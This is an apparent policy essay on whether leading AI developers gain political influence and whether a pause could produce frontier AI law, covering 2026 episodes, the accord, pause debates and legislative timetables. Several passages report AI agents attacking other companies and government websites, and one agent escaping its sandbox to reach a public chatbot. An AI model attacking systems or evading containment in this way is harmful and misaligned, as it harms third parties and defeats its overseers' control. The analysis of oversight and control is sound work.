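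Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, and it had just blocked two models. But he had proposed a law with set standards and independent tests, and the government instead issued Anthropic a directive under export rules written for other purposes. Any effect Anthropic's advocacy had here was hardly the one it intended.

Anthropic worked with the department during the review, so it had access throughout. It is hard to say whether its arguments shortened the suspension, because the department might have finished in 18 days anyway. The suspension was a significant loss for a leading developer, since the median top-ranked model has kept its place for about seven weeks and 18 days is more than a third of that.

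The directive is also the clearest case of a government restricting a company because its models were so capable. Officials would have had no reason to keep the models from foreigners who could get equally capable ones at home. OpenAI learned from the directive and, two weeks later, limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked.

### From the staff letter to the White House accord

Meanwhile, people inside the companies were asking for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Amodei used the same title for his first essay on the subject.

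Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI was now doing so much of the work of building the next generation of AI that progress could outrun anyone's ability to control it. The second reason was the summer incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

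1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

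Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needed government help, partly because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Karpf reports that two rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, reacted favourably. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and says that all three agreed within hours. Trent thought, however, that "frontier" was working as a moat around the companies already there, and that warnings of catastrophe had always been Anthropic's best marketing. Agreeing was easy, since none of the three had to slow down by himself. Still, the leaders of four frontier developers had now said in public that they would accept a common limit, so rivals' refusal to discuss one was no longer the obvious obstacle.

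Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different line. Nearly all the leading developers were asking for roughly the same thing, so if leading on capability were enough to win policy, it should have worked then.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for all of it. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord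 mentions that laws might eventually make sense but creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatures are evidence about access. Eighteen companies had someone at the White House lunch that day, but only six signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Five of those six were at or near the frontier. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. As with the order in May, the list was much shorter when the subject was how to build frontier models, and a developer that had been paused for a year could easily have been at the lunch without being asked to sign.

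The accord is weaker evidence of influence. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his first one, and one of its layers is an outside evaluator. But an auditor who checks whether controls work may see far less than someone with an employee's access. Three of the signatories had also just disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they shouldn't have, so the White House had its own reason to want a promise. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies were already following several of the practices.

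Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In Sacks's reading, the accord was a substitute for a law, and Anthropic's signature made it more convincing. On the day OpenAI's president signed it, Altman presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

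Amodei's third step seemed to do better. During Xi's state visit in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his next essay. But governments usually prepare such agreements for months, so an essay published less than two weeks before the state dinner is unlikely to have caused this one.

### Amodei's second essay

In November Amodei moved from a plan for companies to an outline for Congress. He wanted a federal law with five elements:

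- an assessment of the risks of models that companies release;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in each developer;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with people no longer setting the pace;
- a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

The outline also left most state laws and companies' liability intact, and it went much further than Anthropic's own draft bill, which had leaked in October. To address the worry about China, Amodei backed three bills to tighten controls on chips. This was the part of his programme most likely to appeal to people who disliked the rest.

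Anthropic was already taking some of these steps alone, such as delaying its next training run and testing a short waiting period. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His Race to the Top may influence other companies, but there is little sign so far that it has influenced Congress.

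There has been little response so far, which is unsurprising after a few days. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on state laws and liability, and supported the chip bills based on what he knew of them, but he considered Anthropic's idea of high standards "woefully inadequate" for the danger. Congress has not passed any of the five elements. The closest legislative response is California's December bill on self-improving AI, which resembles Amodei's speed limit. Its sponsors may have taken the idea from him, or they may have been worried about the same thing.

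### The cryptography findings

The strongest case for staying at the frontier came at the end of the period. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government before telling the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when" and would not publish their methods.

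Officials and companies spent an untidy week getting the news out, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, recount:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Outside cryptographers called it impractical, and it was unrelated to the secret findings. |
| 2 December | After hearing from AI companies in private, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to hurry their move to newer encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other technology companies supported it. |
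| 2 December | The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the findings were theirs. The White House circulated their statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. |

The NSA had referred to "a significant threat" in its own notice of 2 December, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the calmer statement from the three agencies, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). By Saturday the government and the companies were coordinating their statements.

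The two companies had about as close access to government as a developer could have. They knew something about the security of the state that the state apparently did not, and they helped decide how the public would hear of it. They also had influence. The NSA changed its advice for the country's most sensitive networks because of what they reported, and it had no other obvious reason to do so that week. A developer that had stopped training before it built those models would have had nothing to report.

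But the two companies made their discoveries independently, so if Anthropic had paused in the spring, the government would still have heard from OpenAI, perhaps somewhat later. Outsiders can't tell how much later because both companies are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret. A second, independent report probably made the first more believable, so Anthropic's contribution had some value, but much less than if only Anthropic had known.

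The influence was also over cryptography rather than AI. The government already wanted everyone to move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and the findings gave it a reason to hurry. This did not require restricting any AI company. In a statement, Clayton asked frontier developers to act responsibly, as they had promised in the accord, and spoke of securing American leadership. The statement did not call for a slowdown, even though AI had just found flaws in systems that nearly everyone relies on.

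### Whether leading was enough

The last column of the table shows whether a government could have got the same thing from another developer. A developer's rank matters most to officials when no other developer could have provided it.

| Episode | Access | Influence | Could a rival have taken the developer's place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute, February | Talks with the defense secretary, then a ban | None on the two disputed uses | Yes, as Hegseth told Anthropic |
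| Claude Mythos, April | Senior officials resumed talks within weeks | Probably prompted the June order, but others weakened it | Not at first |
| Export controls, June | Contact with the Commerce Department during its review | Little over the decision, uncertain over its end | Not relevant, since officials wanted to restrict the models |
| First essay and the accord, September | One of six signatories | Small: a voluntary promise of outside evaluation | Partly, because rivals supported the same plan |
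| Second essay, November | No special access needed | None visible in Congress yet | Anyone could have published the outline |
| Cryptography, December | Close consultation with security agencies | Large over the timing of upgrades, none visible over AI rules | Yes, because two companies made the discovery |

Being a leading developer was not enough to secure even access, as Anthropic learned in February. A surprising capability was enough, or nearly enough: both times that officials moved quickly to engage with a developer, in April and December, the developer had found a weakness that they had to address whatever they thought of the company. This advantage is narrower than being first in a ranking, and it lasts only until someone else finds the same weakness.

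None of these episodes gave a developer a binding rule on frontier AI that it had asked for. Anthropic led for much of the year and had its main rivals' support in September, but still got only an accord that it regarded as a beginning. It might have got less if it had ranked lower. Even so, a developer's potential losses in Washington from pausing are limited, because even the leaders weren't winning the legislation they wanted there. A developer may have more to lose at the state level, since California and New York did pass some of what Anthropic supported.

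The companies' capable models also made them targets for government control. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act made sense only if the military badly wanted Claude, and the Commerce Department applied its controls to the company's two best models. A developer that paused would gradually escape such controls as other models overtook its own.

The supply-chain designation, by contrast, arose from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. OpenAI and Google had comparable models but no such quarrel, and neither was designated. Pausing would not protect a developer from similar treatment, and campaigning for limits that the administration opposed might well invite more of it. Anthropic regained access to the White House in April because it had a new model that officials wanted. A developer that had paused would need to have kept such a model in reserve or rely on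 the courts, which have so far protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies but not its military contracts.

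## Could a developer that paused turn its signal into law?

In November 2026 several writers on AI safety argued over whether a careful developer should stop even if others didn't. Most of them cared more about who would build the first superintelligent system than about lobbying. But each position rests partly on a guess about how governments would respond if a leading company stopped, and those guesses differ widely.

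### The argument over stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). He says its supporters think that a company worried about AI must stop whether or not its rivals do, and that worried employees should resign. He objects that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

Alexander's own first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His fallback, Plan C, is for the companies that take alignment seriously to agree on a pause among themselves. It would last as long as their joint lead over everyone else, perhaps two months or six, and they would spend it on alignment research with very advanced models. A company that stopped earlier would have no lead left to spend. Alexander therefore thinks a lone stop sacrifices Plan C for an "infinitesimal" gain in the chance of Plan A, or for none. Decker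 (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, agrees, on the grounds that only a company with a lead can afford to delay when something looks dangerous. (An AI company sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.)

The word "infinitesimal" is a claim about political influence, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on it. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) supposed that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it quickly, and 60% if a rival does. Suppose also that the chance is 95% if a binding rule slows everyone, and that no such rule will come unless the company pauses. If *q* is the chance that its pause produces the rule, an open-ended stop is better than carrying on only if:

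0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80

That requires *q* to be above 57%. Suppose instead that the company resumes after a few months if nobody follows, having lost a tenth of its 20-point advantage. The 0.60 then becomes 0.78, and *q* needs to be only about 12%. An open-ended stop might impress governments more because the company gives up more, but on these invented numbers it would have to be almost five times as likely to produce a law.

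Irving makes the same distinction, without the arithmetic, when he defends his conditional pause against Alexander. An open-ended stop rewards a rival for continuing, because the rival can keep the lead it gains, but under a conditional pause that reward lasts only until the company restarts.

A conditional pause has its own weakness, which Irving partly concedes. The company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, and companies seldom do that. If Google delayed one training run or signed another voluntary accord, it would be unclear whether that counted as following, and a board that was losing customers would be tempted to decide that it did not. Rivals that expected the pause to be short could also wait it out.

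Some campaigners for a pause already wanted something similar. Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, who spoke at protests for a pause, describing a plan in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the offer is serious, and resuming only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

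Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on the companies, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He accepts that an extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable versions to help it on balance. He also thinks that people who resign while raising the alarm obviously get results.

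Resignations certainly attract public attention, but employees can get it without resigning. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,386 people who still worked at frontier developers, called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down. Two months later the White House produced an accord that does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Resignations on that scale would have shown much more sincerity, but the administration objected to slowing down at all, and it is not clear that greater sincerity would have changed that.

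Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to an ordinary race for dominance. In both, a company says that AI is dangerous and that, as one of the good guys, it must build faster than the bad ones. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and a race in which every company trusts only itself fails that test.

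Buterin's objection is moral, but it also explains why Plan C is unconvincing to a legislator. Until the last few months, a company that follows it behaves exactly like one that cares only about winning. Officials would have to take its intentions on trust while they were writing the rules. A company that paused would at least have done something its competitors had not.

In a reply to Buterin reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander argues that trying and failing to strike a bargain does not oblige the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a nuclear power to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons. These analogies are good arguments against a shutdown but much weaker ones against a conditional pause. A country that has scrapped its warheads cannot get them back in a few weeks, whereas a paused developer keeps its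 chips and most of its staff.

Nuclear powers also have no government above them, whereas American AI companies do. In Pace's alternative analogy, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. The American government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a developer within a day, but it is unclear whether it wants to stop all of them.

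### How long laws take

Even a government that is willing to pass a law needs time to do it. The table shows the timetable for four laws and bills on frontier AI, in months from the day each was introduced.

| Law or bill | Introduced | Signed or vetoed | Months | Duties for developers began | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | 7.7 | Never | – |
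| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 8.7 | 1 January 2026 | 11.8 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 | 9.5 | 1 January 2027 | 21.9 |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | Signed 13 June 2024 | 37.8 | 2 August 2025, for general-purpose models | 51.4 |

A leading developer that stops will probably lose first place within weeks, and free models will probably match its last release within three to ten months. If it stops on the day a legislator introduces a state bill, free models would match that release sometime between six and a half months before the governor's decision and about two months after it. The three pauses below differ in length, but all start on the day the bill is introduced.

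| Length of pause | The developer when it ends | A state bill | A law as slow as the EU's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Probably no longer first, but close enough to return | Still in the legislature, though the RAISE Act was a week from passing | Barely started |
| 12 months | Free models have probably matched its last release | Signed or vetoed two to four months earlier | A third of the way to signature |
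| 24 months | Far behind, with a slow and expensive return ahead | In force for a year if it moved like SB 53, or for two months if it moved like the RAISE Act | 14 months from signature |

A three-month pause could help a bill through its early committees but would end before the bill became law. A 12-month pause would outlast the whole legislative process in either state, but the developer's models would probably be ordinary by the time the governor decided. After 24 months, a new law might finally bind the developer's rivals, but the developer might be unable to catch up with them. Meta needed about 18 months and many billions of dollars to recover from a slump, even though it never stopped training.

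These timetables also leave out the work before a bill exists. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, published an outline of the first in September 2023. California therefore took two years to get from an outline to a signed law, with one veto in between.

A developer could save time by pausing when a bill is already under way. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament proposed strict ones in June 2023, and negotiators settled them that December. GPT-4 led for about a year, so a developer that paused with the world's best model that June could still have had the best model in December. Leads have since become much shorter, without legislatures becoming any faster.

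California's new bill on self-improving AI offers a similar opportunity. If the bill follows the legislature's usual calendar, the next governor will have to decide on it by about mid-October 2027. A developer that paused in December 2026 could support the bill from the start, but free models would probably catch up with the developer's best model before the governor decided.

A developer that paused after an alarming discovery might get an executive order before its rivals caught up. President Trump signed his order on frontier models within about two months of Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Mythos. But an order is easier to reverse than a law, and Trump's ended up voluntary.

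### Laws written without a frontier model

The people who wrote the American state laws had no frontier models of their own. In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and then campaigning for it.

| Law or bill | Legislators | Outside sponsors or supporters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Scott Wiener | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice |
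| SB 53 | Scott Wiener | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |
| RAISE Act | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | Encode and other safety groups campaigned for it |

Encode began as a youth group, and the Center for AI Safety is a research nonprofit. Bores had a computer science degree and had worked as a software engineer, so New York's legislature had some expertise of its own. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener added broad transparency duties to SB 53 the next month.

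These groups got two frontier laws signed in 2025, more than any frontier developer has achieved by lobbying in Washington. They had friendly legislators and well-drafted text, much as Hall and Deardorff would predict. A developer that paused could supply the same coalition with money and engineers for years.

The most successful safety groups have gotten companies to publish and report things. Even SB 1047, the strictest of the three bills, would not have limited how fast anyone could train. A developer that paused to obtain such a limit would be asking for more than these groups have yet won.

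Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the most cited researchers in AI, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit to review the evidence on advanced AI. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU's code of practice. His group covered how developers should reduce severe risks.

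The International AI Safety Report deliberately recommends no policies, so its influence on laws is hard to trace. The code is better evidence of Bengio's influence, because companies that sign it have agreed to follow text that his group helped to write. He has this influence because of his scientific reputation and because he does not work for a developer. A paused developer's best researchers might have similar reputations, but they would be independent only if they left.

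Developers' support still mattered at some points. SB 53 could require companies to publish safety frameworks because several companies had already shown that this was practical. Support also seems to matter late in the legislative process, when a governor is hearing that a bill will drive the industry away. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which got a lukewarm response from Anthropic, and signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. This is consistent with support mattering, although SB 53 was also a much milder bill.

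Anthropic gave that endorsement on 8 September 2025, eight months after Wiener introduced the bill. If it had stopped training in January to help the bill pass, it would have been falling behind for eight months by the time its endorsement was most useful. The endorsement would also have been less persuasive, because it reassures a governor to hear a company still competing at the frontier say it can live with the rules. A company that had left would be endorsing rules that mainly burdened others.

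### OpenAI's training pause in 2026

The closest thing to a real test was a pause by OpenAI. On 20 July 2026, it discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It then stopped training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

That pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that it applied to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for the models OpenAI was preparing to deploy. By 18 August smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was worried about the attack and about tests suggesting that its coming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities.

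A month later, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models a second time, and one of its staff wrote that it had stopped running the most capable ones. The company set no date for resuming. It said it would first confirm the repair and then try to break the system again.

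OpenAI did not visibly lose access to officials. It attended the White House meeting on model testing on 4 August, when its first pause was probably still in effect, though Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked when the slowdown had begun. Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council in the week after the September escape. On 29 September, days after OpenAI announced the second pause, its president signed the White House accord.

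But this is very weak evidence of what a longer pause would do. Two weeks is less than a third of the time the median top-ranked model stays on top. People expected OpenAI to resume, and it still had models that few others could match. Officials also had an unusual reason to talk to the company, because its agents had broken into government websites in the United States and Australia. That could have increased its access for a while.

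The pauses also didn't show much about sincerity. A company whose agents are attacking strangers has to do something, even if its leaders care only about lawsuits. OpenAI was repairing its own security and did not make resumption depend on a law or on what its rivals did, so governments had no demand to accept or refuse.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, is a slightly better signal because no incident forced it. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and was moving its computers to the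 next stage, as it would have done anyway, and outsiders had no way to check this.

### Which pause would keep the most standing

The designs below are in order of how much standing a developer would lose by using them, starting with the least. The order is a judgement, since nobody has tried most of the designs.

| Design | Standing the developer would keep | What it gives up as a signal |
|---|---|---|
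| Delay one training run by a few weeks | Nearly all | Costs little and looks like ordinary scheduling |
| Pause jointly with the other leading developers | Nearly all, because their ranking hardly changes | Doesn't show that any one company would pay the price alone, and may look like a cartel |
| Stop training but let government institutes study a stronger unreleased model | A good deal, until rivals match that model | The company keeps part of the advantage it says it is giving up |
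| Stop for a fixed time and resume if nobody follows | A good deal for some months, with customers and researchers still in place | Rivals and officials can wait for it to end |
| Stop until a legislature decides on a particular bill | Less by the time of the vote, after perhaps eight to ten months | Looks like bargaining, and opponents gain by delaying the vote |
| Stop indefinitely while staff resign | Little, because expertise and revenue go too | Almost nothing |

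A joint pause would burden the companies least, but it needs rivals to agree. Among the designs a developer could adopt alone, the fixed pause looks best, particularly if it starts when a suitable bill is already advancing through the legislature. The company would keep selling its existing models, which would support its policy influence as well as its finances, since even CA23, which criticizes Anthropic's strategy, describes commercial success as very useful for influencing policy.

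A six-month pause might be reasonable. If it began three months after a bill was introduced, it would end at about the time a governor had to decide on the bill. The developer could say in advance what would persuade it to extend the pause, such as a signed law or a written commitment from named competitors that outsiders could verify. Precise terms would remove some of the ambiguity Irving worries about, though rivals would also learn the minimum they had to do.

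The developer would give up less in such a pause than in an open-ended one, so the pause would be less persuasive. Outside evaluators like those already working inside Anthropic could make it somewhat more persuasive by confirming that the training runs had stopped and that the staff had moved to other work. An official would then have to take much less on trust. But a legislator who opposed limits on AI could believe the evaluators' whole report and still vote against the bill.
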